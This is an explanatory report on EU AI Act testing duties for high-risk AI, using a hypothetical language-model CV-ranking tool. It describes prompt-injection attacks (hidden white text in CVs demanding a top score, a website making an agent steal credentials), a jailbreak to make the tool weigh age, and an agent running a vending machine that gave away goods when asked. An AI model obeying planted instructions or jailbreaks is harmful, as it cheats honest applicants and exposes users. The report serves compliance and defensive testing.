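# Testing high-risk AI systems for intended use and foreseeable misuse

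## Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and the rules for high-risk AI

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a few practices, places few requirements on most systems, and sets its strictest product requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under those requirements, a company must test a high-risk system before selling it in the EU and, when managing the system's risks, consider both its intended use and its foreseeable misuse.

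Product safety law has long used the concepts of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A screwdriver is meant for driving screws, but manufacturers know that people also open paint tins with it, so a blade that shatters when used that way is badly designed. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI, because one system can serve many uses and its behaviour depends on inputs the manufacturer has never seen.

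### A tool that ranks job applications

In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a tool that ranks applications for entry-level retail jobs, such as cashier or shelf stacker. The company built the tool on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to process and produce ordinary language), which it rents from another firm. For each vacancy, the tool takes in the job advertisement, the applicants' CVs and their answers to a short form. It scores each application from 0 to 100, adds a few lines of explanation, and lists the applications from highest to lowest score.

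The buyer is a supermarket chain, whose recruiters and store managers use the tool. According to the instructions for use, its purpose is to rank applications by how well they fit the advertised criteria, so that a trained recruiter can decide which to read first. The recruiter reads every application before rejecting anyone. The tool affects the applicants, who never operate it. Many of them are looking for a first job, and some are under 18. The draft European standard on risk management, *AI Risk Management* in iTeh Standards' catalogue, classes under-18s as a vulnerable group. Its notes also include people whose circumstances make them depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood.

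A recruiter with 300 applications for eight cashier posts works through the whole list from the top and picks 25 people to interview. In November, when 2,000 people have applied for Christmas jobs, the same recruiter might reject everyone the tool scored below 60 without opening their files. The recruiter is a legitimate user and means no harm, but the tool's instructions prohibit this, and nobody will notice if the tool has scored a good applicant badly.

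An outsider can also manipulate the system through prompt injection. For example, an applicant can hide a line of white text on the white background of a CV, instructing the language model to give this candidate the top score. The model receives the CV as text alongside the software company's instructions, and may follow the applicant's line as if the company had written it.

Functional testing checks whether a system does what its specification requires, on inputs that represent its intended use. Testers could run several hundred realistic applications through the recruitment tool and compare its ranking with the judgement of experienced recruiters. Adversarial testing searches for inputs or conditions that make a system fail or cause harm. For the recruitment tool, testers would hide instructions in CVs in as many ways as they could think of and count how often a weak candidate was ranked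 at the top.

### Why the tool counts as high-risk

*Article 6* of the AI Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Under the first, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and if those laws also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

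The other route is Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses under headings such as education, law enforcement and employment. Point 4(a), as reproduced in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which includes the recruitment tool. The first draft example on the European Commission's *Employment* page is nearly the same product, software that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters. The Commission classes it as high-risk even though the recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement algorithmic recommendations", because the scores are a primary input to the decision.

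A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment. The European Commission would exempt software that arranges CVs in a searchable database, and software that schedules interviews. The provider of the ranking tool probably could not claim an exemption by arguing that ranking is only preparation because a recruiter reads everything afterwards. Under Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, including their performance at work, and scoring named applicants on their suitability for a job seems clearly to fit that definition. A provider that relies on an exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the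 system in an EU database.

### Provider, deployer and conformity assessment

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the system. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. The firm that rents out the language model supplies a component, which does not make it the provider of the recruitment tool.

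The supermarket chain could take on the provider's obligations if it put its own brand on the tool or substantially modified it. The same could happen to a company that gives a new, high-risk purpose to a system that was not classed as high-risk.

Before the tool goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to demonstrate that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For most listed uses, including employment, *Article 43* (European Commission text) prescribes "internal control", which means that the provider does the assessment itself. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies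 that the design and development process matches that documentation.

AI in regulated products is assessed under the relevant product law, often by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. Providers of biometric systems need a notified body whenever they have not fully applied the relevant European standards. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to employment tools. Until it does, no independent assessor has to examine the recruitment tool before it reaches the supermarket, and the evidence for its safety comes from the provider's own tests and records. National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can check that evidence afterwards.

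### How the provider's own materials draw the line

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the provider's instructions for use, promotional and sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but that people's predictable behaviour could bring about, or the system's contact with other software, AI or not. For example, an applicant might have a chatbot rewrite a CV to echo every phrase in the job advertisement, and the ranking tool would then be scoring the chatbot's work.

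By definition, a use cannot be both intended and misuse, and the provider's own materials determine which it is. This gives the provider considerable control and an incentive to describe the purpose narrowly and call everything else misuse. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to limit this. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough when the examples or the product positioning promote them. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

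Advertising can affect what counts as a system's intended purpose. The recruitment tool's instructions require a recruiter to read every file, but suppose the sales team advertises it with the line "Clear 2,000 applications before lunch". A regulator could then fairly treat rejecting people on their score alone as part of the intended purpose, because the provider appears to be selling the tool for that use. This matters for testing because *Article 9*, in the European Commission's text, requires tests to ensure that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose, but covers misuse under the evaluation of risks.

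Removing the line from the brochure would make rejection by score misuse again, but it would still be very predictable. In its examples of high-risk recruitment software, the European Commission describes a background-check system whose flags may lead to candidates being excluded before anyone reviews their files, and employment agency staff who may rely heavily on rankings to get through large volumes of applications. A provider of a ranking tool would therefore find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen rejection by score.

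The hidden text in the CV is harder to classify as foreseeable misuse, because Article 3(13) is about use and the applicant does not operate the tool. It could still be covered under notes in the draft risk management standard, by which misuse can be intentional, a user is anyone who interacts with the deployed system, and cyber threats can themselves be hazards. A sensible provider would plan for the attack however it is classified.

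In a hypothetical case from the legal magazine CEE Legal Matters, Microsoft bans the use of its general assistant, Copilot, for filtering job applications, but someone in a company screens CVs with it anyway. That could change the assistant's intended purpose for the company and make the company the provider of a high-risk system. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, sees a potential "massive time bomb" in these provisions, because companies might become providers without realising it. On the Commission's draft reading, though, a vendor's ban would protect the vendor only if its other materials were consistent with the ban.

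The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. However, the legislature has also strengthened the role of the provider's stated purpose on the product route. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats a safety function as an intended purpose that the provider determines, and excludes functions that serve only convenience or efficiency. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, adds that a component whose failure would endanger people's health and safety still counts as a safety component.

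### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the deadlines. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. The requirements for listed uses, including recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

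Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Cooley explains that the exemption applies by type and model, so once a provider has lawfully placed one unit on the market, it can keep supplying others of the same type and model as long as the design remains materially unchanged. A recruitment tool on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for a time, though products built on language models rarely go unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

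### Harmonised standards

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act sets its requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. The European Commission requests them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

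Work on the standards is far behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed their first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. They have since finished one standard, EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system, or how it organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard in support of the Act, and it was cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The rest were still in development in October, including a draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May.

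The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, matters most for testing. It also went to enquiry, the stage at which national members and stakeholders comment, in May 2026. In Germany the public comment period did not close until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The iTeh Standards catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. If prEN 18228 moves at the same pace and there are no further delays, providers would have the presumption of conformity for risk management from early July 2027, five months before the rules for listed uses apply.

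The standards bodies have tried to speed up their work. Under a decision that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary, a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote and go straight to publication. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so a flaw that a commenter spots may still appear in the first edition. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

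The risk management draft has a clause on identifying foreseeable misuse and a chapter on testing, which covers the test plan, testing in real-world conditions and reporting. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risks but does not specify the acceptable levels. The company behind the recruitment tool will therefore have to decide how often the tool may misjudge a good applicant, and be ready to defend the figure.

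## What the EU AI Act requires providers to test

Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, requires providers to test high-risk systems, but it mentions foreseeable misuse only in connection with evaluating risks. It is therefore debatable whether the provider of a recruitment tool must test what happens when recruiters reject applicants by score, or must only consider this and record its conclusions. The wording is awkward, but on balance it supports a duty to test.

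### The steps in Article 9

Paragraph 2, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out four steps that the provider repeats throughout the system's life. Under point (a), the provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. Under point (b), it estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. Under point (c), it adds risks found by monitoring the system after sale. Point (d) requires measures against the risks found under point (a).

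Article 3(2) of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. One possible harm from the recruitment tool is that a good applicant loses the chance of a job because the tool misread an unusual CV. This will happen occasionally if the recruiter reads every file, but if the recruiter rejects everyone scored below 60 without reading their files, it will happen to every good applicant whom the tool wrongly scores below 60.

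Paragraph 5 requires that the risk remaining after the provider's measures be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it must add controls if appropriate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

Article 9(6) requires providers to test high-risk AI systems to identify the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures. The tests must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. Under Article 9(8), providers must test during development as appropriate, and in any event before the system goes on the market. They must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have set beforehand and that suit the intended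 purpose.

### The case for analysis alone

On a narrow reading, a provider must analyse foreseeable misuse but need not test for it. The wording supports this reading fairly well. Paragraphs 6 and 8 mention the intended purpose but not misuse. Article 3(18) defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and Article 3(57) defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose. The legislature expressly included misuse in Articles 13 and 14, so its absence from the testing paragraphs looks deliberate.

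A provider can also evaluate a risk without running a test. The recruitment company could interview recruiters, study how customers used an earlier version, and read the research on people who rely too heavily on software. It might conclude that rejection by score is likely in November and serious for the applicants, and add a warning to the instructions. Another argument is practical, since a provider can draw up a reasonably complete set of tests for one intended purpose but not for all the ways people might misuse a product.

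*Recital 65* of the EU AI Act is poor support for the narrow reading, in which a provider's duty on foreseeable misuse stops at analysis. A recital is part of an EU law's preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles but which cannot override them. This one says providers should identify the risks of foreseeable misuse and implement measures against them. It adds that these measures should not require specific additional training of the system, although it encourages providers to consider such training. That limit does not rule out testing, because a provider can test a model without retraining it.

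### The case for testing against misuse

The broad reading relies on the first sentence of paragraph 6. If testing is meant to identify the most appropriate measures, and some of those measures address misuse, the tests must also help the provider choose among the measures for misuse.

Suppose the recruitment company wants to stop recruiters from rejecting people by score. It could put a warning on the screen, replace the scores with broad bands, place a few low-scoring applications near the top of the list at random, or disable the reject button until the recruiter has opened the file. But recruiters might stop noticing the warning by the second day, and might open and close files just to unlock the button. The company probably can't tell which measure works without watching recruiters use the alternatives on a large pile of applications, which is a test under conditions of misuse.

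The second sentence of paragraph 6 supports this argument because it requires tests to ensure compliance with a section that includes duties about misuse. Article 14(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks that may emerge in intended use or under foreseeable misuse. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider that has tested its system only with careful recruiters who had plenty of time has little evidence that its oversight measures meet these requirements.

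Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested and validated the system. A provider would find it hard to state a tested level of cybersecurity without having attacked the system. The instructions must also disclose any known or foreseeable circumstance, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

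One objection to the argument from "this Section" is that it would require testing to establish things it can't. For example, the section requires the instructions to include the provider's contact details, which no software test can confirm. Many other requirements in the section also concern documentation or process. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters sorted by content. The raters classed 40 as duties to run a process, 20 as duties to document something, and only 27 as directly addressing a source of risk specific to AI.

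A provider can therefore check most of the section by inspecting its own processes and paperwork. However, 8 of the 12 requirements in Article 14 and 6 of the 8 in Article 15 were in the group about AI risks, and the broad reading depends on both articles. These figures are approximate because the raters were all AI engineers or researchers from one institution and agreed least often about that group. Paragraph 6 is best read as requiring tests where a test can show compliance, and other evidence elsewhere.

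Paragraph 8 requires metrics and thresholds to suit the intended purpose, but the provider can still apply them in situations it did not intend. Manufacturers of child-resistant medicine bottles, for example, test the caps on small children, although nobody intends small children to open the bottles. The purpose of the bottle still matters to the result, because adults must be able to get at the medicine.

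### The mismatch between paragraphs 2(d) and 5(a)

Point 2(d) is the hardest provision to reconcile with the broad reading, because it requires measures against risks identified under point (a), which covers only intended use. On a literal reading, a provider would have to evaluate the risks of misuse but not address them. But paragraph 5(a) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which seems to include the risks of misuse.

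A lawyer could try to reconcile the two in the provider's favour. Paragraph 5 is about the measures "referred to in paragraph 2, point (d)", so arguably it cannot extend those measures to other risks. And only the risks of intended use are both identified under point (a) and evaluated under point (b).

This reading leads to strange results. The recruitment company could learn from its own monitoring that recruiters were rejecting hundreds of people unread, evaluate the risk as serious, and still have no duty under Article 9 to adopt a measure against it. The reading also fits poorly with Article 13, which requires information about misuse and refers back to the risks in Article 9(2), because Article 9(5) lists information for deployers as one kind of measure. A provider also cannot evaluate a risk under point (b) without first identifying it. The drafters may have failed to adjust one cross-reference.

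The drafting history does not settle whether paragraph 5 covers misuse. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the remaining risk had to be acceptable provided that people used the system as intended or misused it in a foreseeable way. The final paragraph 5 omits this condition. The legislature may have wanted to exclude misuse, but the condition also limited the provider's responsibility, so removing it could just as well have widened the duty.

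The mismatch has limited practical effect, because misuse often makes an existing hazard worse. The tool can misread an unusual CV in intended use, so the company has to identify that hazard under point (a) and take measures against it under point (d). Rejecting applicants by score makes harm from that hazard more likely. The literal wording leaves a real gap only where the hazard does not exist in intended use. For example, a warehouse manager might borrow the tool to rank forklift drivers, and the tool might ignore whether they hold a licence. In that case, the duty to act has to come from paragraph 5(a), read with Recital 65.

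The broad reading is stronger overall. The narrow reading fits the words "intended purpose" in paragraphs 6 and 8 well, but it gives the first sentence of paragraph 6 no role when a measure is aimed at misuse. It also allows a provider to declare that its oversight complies with Article 14(2) without having tried it under the conditions Article 14(2) covers.

Under the broad reading, a provider does not have to test every misuse it can foresee or make the system perform well when people misuse it. For example, the recruitment tool's provider has to show that the safeguards against rejecting applicants without reading their applications work well enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable, but the tool's ranking need not be good enough for that use. Some safeguards need very little testing. If the tool refuses any vacancy outside retail, an hour spent trying to enter other vacancies may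 be enough to show that the refusal works.

The requirements do not apply to recruitment tools until December 2027, so authorities have not yet had occasion to enforce either reading against such a tool. The narrow reading is still arguable, but relying on it would be risky for a provider. Paragraph 8 requires testing before the system goes on the market, so a provider that later learned the narrow reading was wrong could not do the missing tests in time.

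### Risks that the provider can do something about

Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through how it builds the system or by supplying adequate technical information. For example, if a supermarket's managers decide not to hire anyone from a certain housing estate, they can do that with or without the tool, and its provider can do little about it. But if they do it by typing a postcode into the tool's field for job criteria, the provider could block postcodes in that field, so Article 9 covers the risk.

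The reference to information makes the limit less strict than it appears, since a provider can warn against almost any misuse. But under paragraph 5(a), the provider must first do what is technically feasible through design. A line in the recruitment tool's manual will therefore not be enough if changing the reject button would have prevented much of the harm at reasonable cost.

A provider may need to run a test to find out whether a measure would reduce a risk at all, so it should be cautious about using paragraph 3 as a reason not to test. The limit also applies only to "the risks referred to in this Article", and Articles 14 and 15 have their own limits. Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and Article 15 requires technical solutions for cybersecurity to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

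### Misuse, attack and interaction with other systems

Article 15 covers failures that can occur even when the deployer makes no mistakes. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit the system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance.

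Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate attacks. They also note that the two paragraphs set different levels of resilience.

The hidden line of white text in a CV is a deliberate attack. The applicant can be considered "unauthorised" even though the supermarket invited everyone to send in a CV, because that invitation gave no one permission to direct the scoring. Paragraph 5 also lists inputs designed to make the model err among the attacks that technical solutions should address where appropriate. Such inputs often arrive through the ordinary input channel, so the provision would be much less useful if everyone allowed to send an input counted as authorised.

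Article 9 also covers the attack, even if it isn't classed as misuse. A recruiter may be following the instructions exactly when the doctored CV arrives. The risk that the CV pushes an honest applicant down the list then arises while the deployer is using the system for its intended purpose, so it falls under Article 9(2)(a) and avoids the problem with Article 9(2)(d).

Some manipulation is harder to classify. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied subtle self-promotional text that adds no qualifications but is meant to sway the model. In controlled experiments, the text reliably improved an applicant's rank when résumés were of similar quality and few applicants used it. When quality varied, it worked less well on average but occasionally lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. Applications for cashier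 jobs are often similar, so the recruitment tool may well be used in the conditions where such text works best.

Applicants have always praised themselves, so it would be odd to treat all self-praise as a cyberattack. It might be workable to distinguish text that targets a weakness of the model from text that would also sway a sensible human reader. Article 15 does not make this distinction. The provider does not have to decide whether the text is an attack, but must still deal with its effect, because a ranking that changes when the qualifications stay the same is also an accuracy problem.

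A legitimate user can also attack the system. A store manager might use a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its restrictions, to make the tool consider applicants' ages. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness. But Article 15(5) fits this case badly because it concerns unauthorised third parties, and the manager is hardly one. Treating the jailbreak as intentional misuse under Article 9 is safer, and the provider would probably run much the same tests either way.

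The table sorts the recruitment examples by where the trouble starts.

| What happens | Where the trouble starts | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter rejects everyone below 60 without opening the files | Legitimate user | Articles 9(2)(b) and 14(2) |
| A store manager uses a jailbreak to make the tool consider age | Legitimate user, on purpose | Article 9(2)(b), possibly Article 15(5) |
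| An applicant hides an instruction to the model in a CV | Third party | Articles 15(5) and 9(2)(a) |
| An applicant has a chatbot rewrite a CV to match the advertisement | Another AI system | Articles 9(2) and 15(4) |
| The supermarket's personnel software cuts CVs off after two pages | Another system | Articles 15(4) and 9(2)(a) |

How the provider should treat chatbot-written CVs depends on its instructions. If they specify that applicants must write their own CVs, scoring a chatbot-written one is a very foreseeable use outside the intended purpose. If the instructions don't cover this, chatbot-written CVs are part of the tool's normal operating conditions, and the provider should include them in its tests of intended use. The shortened CVs involve no misuse and no attacker, but an applicant whose best experience is on page three still loses out.

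*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical screening system into five stages. Software extracts information from the CVs and job descriptions, turns it into numerical representations, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and people then make the final decision. Problems with hidden text and missing pages arise during extraction, where the provider could compare the software's output with what a human reader sees. Rejection by score happens between the shortlist and the final decision, and even perfect extraction would not prevent it.

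These problems can also combine. A recruiter who reads the whole file may well notice that the top-ranked candidate has never held a job and question the score of 98, but one who trusts the score will not, so the misuse allows the attack to do its full damage. A provider that tests the two separately could underestimate both. Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how measures under the different requirements interact, and a measure against one problem can cause another. For example, a filter that marks down CVs with strange formatting may stop some attacks but penalise honest applicants who used an unusual template.

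What counts as passing depends on the class of problem. For misuse by a recruiter, the provider has to reduce the remaining risk to people's health, safety or rights to an acceptable level, within the limit in paragraph 3. For an attack, Article 15(5) requires resilience whether or not the provider has identified a particular harm, with technical solutions that suit the circumstances. Under *Recital 77* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a high-risk system that also falls under the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products may be able to show its cybersecurity by meeting the essential requirements of those rules. This option doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so the provider would still have to test the effects of shortened CVs.

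### How well the articles fit AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, often by operating other software, with little human supervision. The recruitment tool is not an agent, since it only scores and ranks candidates. A later version might write to applicants, book interviews and look up references by itself. That version would still be high-risk because it would evaluate candidates.

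Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 15 suits AI agents poorly. The attacks listed in paragraph 5 involve tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, but an attacker can also exploit an agent by steering it through a long series of steps that each look harmless. They also argue that accuracy presupposes a correct answer, which many of an agent's tasks do not have. Robustness is more relevant, but the measures Article 15 suggests, such as backups and fail-safe plans, are for technical faults.

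One example is an office vending machine that Anthropic's model Claude ran as an agent. Employees got steep discounts just by asking. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, an improved version lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Nothing in the system had broken, and the customers were people it was supposed to deal with.

Article 15 covers some attacks on agents better than this criticism suggests. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a case in which hidden instructions on a website made Google's Antigravity agent steal a user's credentials and code. The white text in the CV used the same trick, but the consequences here were worse because the agent could act. The opening words of paragraph 5 cover this case because a third party altered what the system did. Technical solutions "shall include, where appropriate" measures against the listed attacks, and Nolte and colleagues read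 the list as non-exhaustive. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the article is broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation. Their criticism is more convincing for harm that builds up over many ordinary exchanges, because no single input has to look like an attack.

Article 9 fills part of the gap. It requires risk management throughout the system's life, covers foreseeable misuse, and does not limit the risks to a fixed list. Schnitzer and colleagues found 40 AI-specific sources of risk in Articles 9 to 15 and regard them as a minimum, because Article 9 leaves the provider to find the others. A provider of a recruitment agent would therefore have to consider whether an applicant could, over a dozen friendly emails, persuade it to reveal other candidates' details. Gardhouse and colleagues think paragraph 3 narrows this duty, since it confines the article to risks that the provider can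 address through design or information. The article may not cover harm that nobody foresaw and that emerges only in use. Point 2(c) would cover some of that harm, but only after it had occurred and monitoring had revealed it.

Providers also depend on information from the maker of the underlying model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank, examined recruitment systems that use another company's language model without further training. The provider of such a system may be unable to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance. Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, but those tests target large-scale risks to society and are unlikely to involve applications for cashier jobs.

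According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Digital Omnibus helps companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by setting up a general office agent to screen job applicants. Such a company can now require the original provider to cooperate. The original provider must disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

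## How other rules write the duty to test

Article 9 leaves the provider of a high-risk system to choose its own tests and thresholds, and does not mention adversarial testing. Other rules are more specific. Some name a test method, some set a pass mark, and some require an outsider to do the testing. A company that sells the recruitment tool in several countries may have to satisfy more than one of these rules.

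### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act does name adversarial testing in its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and are often built into other companies' products. The language model inside the recruitment tool may well be one. *Article 55* requires providers of these models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". A systemic risk comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on it, affecting public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement by the Commission starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

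This wording slightly supports the narrow reading of Article 9, although a model with no single intended purpose needed different wording anyway. Article 55 does not specify how hard testers should try to break the model, or what result is good enough. Recital 114 of the EU AI Act mentions both internal and independent external testing.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies much of the missing detail in its chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that signs can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but following it is not conclusive proof.

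Signatories must evaluate a model before it goes on the market. The methods the Code suggests include red teaming, sets of questions, simulations and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. The evaluations must also include open-ended testing, to find behaviour that nobody predicted. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misusers in the risk scenario. If a criminal group could retrain the model or connect it to other software, the testers have to try that too. They must also test whether the model's safeguards hold under attack, to the extent that the provider relies on them to call the risk acceptable.

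The provider of the recruitment tool could borrow the rule that testers should match the misuser's resources. A typical applicant has a laptop, a free chatbot and a few free evenings, so tests that try only one obvious line of white text would underestimate what applicants can do.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the signatory can already treat as a safe reference. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the signatory must foresee no materially different risk scenario. The second is for a signatory that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then account for the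 extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code gives evaluators more time and better access than many testers get. They must have adequate time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, they also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which helps them tell whether a model can't do something dangerous or only refuses to.

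Each signatory defines its own tiers of risk rather than meeting a common pass mark. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory adds a safety margin and justifies the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Its report must reach the AI Office before the model goes on the market. The report must include at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples.

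### China's paired question banks

China has a standard with fixed pass marks for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion, so it probably wouldn't cover a recruitment tool sold only to employers. The current text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), is numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory.

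The 2025 standard follows *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Under that document, providers should assess their service, either themselves or through an outside agency, and submit the report when they file the service with the authorities. The 2025 standard also supports filing, so it has more practical force than the word "recommended" suggests.

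A provider that follows the standard's assessment method builds two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model must refuse, covering 17 types of risk, such as incitement to separatism, promotion of terrorism and discrimination by age or sex. The second contains questions the model must not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions at random from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

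The second bank is needed because either rate is easy to achieve alone. A model can get a perfect score on the first bank by refusing everything, or on the second by answering everything. A model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart will refuse about the same share of each, so it can't refuse more than 95% of the first bank and less than 5% of the second. To meet both thresholds, it has to distinguish a question that promotes ethnic hatred from one about the history of an ethnic group. Without the second bank, a cautious company would have good reason to make its model refuse anything that sounded political.

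A third bank of at least 2,000 questions tests what the model produces when it does answer. The questions cover 31 types of risk, including privacy violations and intellectual property infringement. People check the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and software checks the answers to at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. This standard is fairly lenient, since a model could give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass.

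The numbers are nearly the same in both versions, but their status has changed. TC260 put the refusal rates in the body of its document. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China moved the bank sizes and refusal rates to an appendix headed "for reference". The 90% rate and the duty to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others remain in the body. A provider could therefore argue that it may show proper refusals another way, though an assessor who used the appendix would still mark a refusal rate of 94% as non-compliant.

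### Use errors and attacks in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses a problem much closer to that of the hurried recruiter. Its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, explains how manufacturers should test whether people can use a device safely. The guidance isn't binding, but if misusing a device by mistake could cause serious harm, FDA reviewers expect to see the test results before it goes on sale.

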